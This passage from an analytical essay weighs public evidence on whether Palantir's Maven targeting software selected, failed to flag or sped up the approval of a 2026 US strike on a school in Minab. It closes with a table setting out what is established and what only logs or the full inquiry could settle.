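"Select" could mean labelling the building as military, putting it on the target list for the first day, or ordering the attack. People very likely labelled the building years earlier. American policy requires people to approve targets, and there is no evidence that software ordered this attack, though the public doesn't know who approved it.

It is unknown whether Maven put the building on the first day's list. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets during planning for the war, which makes a role in Minab plausible, but the Post did not connect Maven to this building. A former senior defence official warned the newspaper against assuming that the strike involved Maven, and would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on a list. The military also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post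 could not determine whether the school was among them.

An old record would have misled a planner who copied it by hand as readily as software that ranked it. The finding of outdated intelligence therefore does little to show which of the two happened (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Reports about the first day's targets don't settle it either. Officials said that American forces had *struck* more than 1,000 targets. Dataconomy writes that Maven reportedly helped *process* 1,000, and The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, *suggested* roughly 1,000. Only the last claim, if true, would make it likely that software proposed the school.

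#### Did it fail to catch the error?

If Erfan's account is accurate, Maven raised no alert about Minab. Whether this was a malfunction depends on what the Pentagon had asked Palantir to build. Palantir's statement suggests that checking the intelligence wasn't Maven's job, but some of its users apparently believed that it was. If they were wrong, their misunderstanding was itself dangerous, because people who expect software to catch old data have less reason to look for it. The contract or the training material could show whether checking was part of Maven's job.

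But CNN's account, as reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), places the warnings inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform", without naming the platform. If it was Maven, the software did show a warning that the data was old, and people failed to act on it. If the warnings were only in the older databases, Maven may have imported the target without them. Researchers could ask Central Command whether a warning in MIDB or MARS also appears on a Maven user's screen, which it could answer without revealing anything about a particular target.

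#### Did its speed reduce human checking?

Defense One (2026) argues that the strike indicates that Maven lets the targeting process move faster than people can validate it. But the same mistake could have happened in a slow campaign, because the building's record had been wrong for about ten years and, according to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

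CNN's sources provide better evidence that haste mattered, describing leaders who demanded targets and analysts who put off less urgent records. The pace of strikes was also exceptional. The US had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, so if it hit about 1,000 of those on the first day, it averaged about 410 a day over the next 11 days. With less pressure, commanders might have postponed striking a low-priority naval compound until someone had checked it.

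The rush therefore probably reduced checking. Maven plausibly made the rush possible by preparing target lists in minutes, but commanders chose how to use the time it saved, and they could have used it to check the old records. To separate the effect of the software from that of the orders, investigators would need to know how long staff spent on each target and how many targets they could have prepared without Maven.

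### The six claims applied to Minab

The six claims used earlier to divide up a safety question can be applied to Maven's part in the strike.

| Claim | What is established | Method | What only logs or the full inquiry could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Close to certain | Public demonstrations | Nothing important |
| An armed force bought it | Close to certain | Contract records | What Palantir had to provide for checking old intelligence |
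| It was in service | Close to certain | User counts, official statements | Which version Central Command had on 28 February |
| Forces used it in the operation | Very likely in the campaign, unknown for the school | Official statements, anonymous testimony | Whether Maven proposed, ranked or only displayed this building |
| It performed at a stated level | It reportedly raised no alert about Minab, and its error rate is unknown | Second-hand testimony from the inquiry | Whether it was meant to raise one, and how many other outdated targets it let through |
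| People controlled it | People could refuse the target, but probably lacked correct information and may have lacked time | Leaks about the missed note and the warnings, staff numbers, pace of strikes | Who approved the target, what was on the screen and how long the review took |
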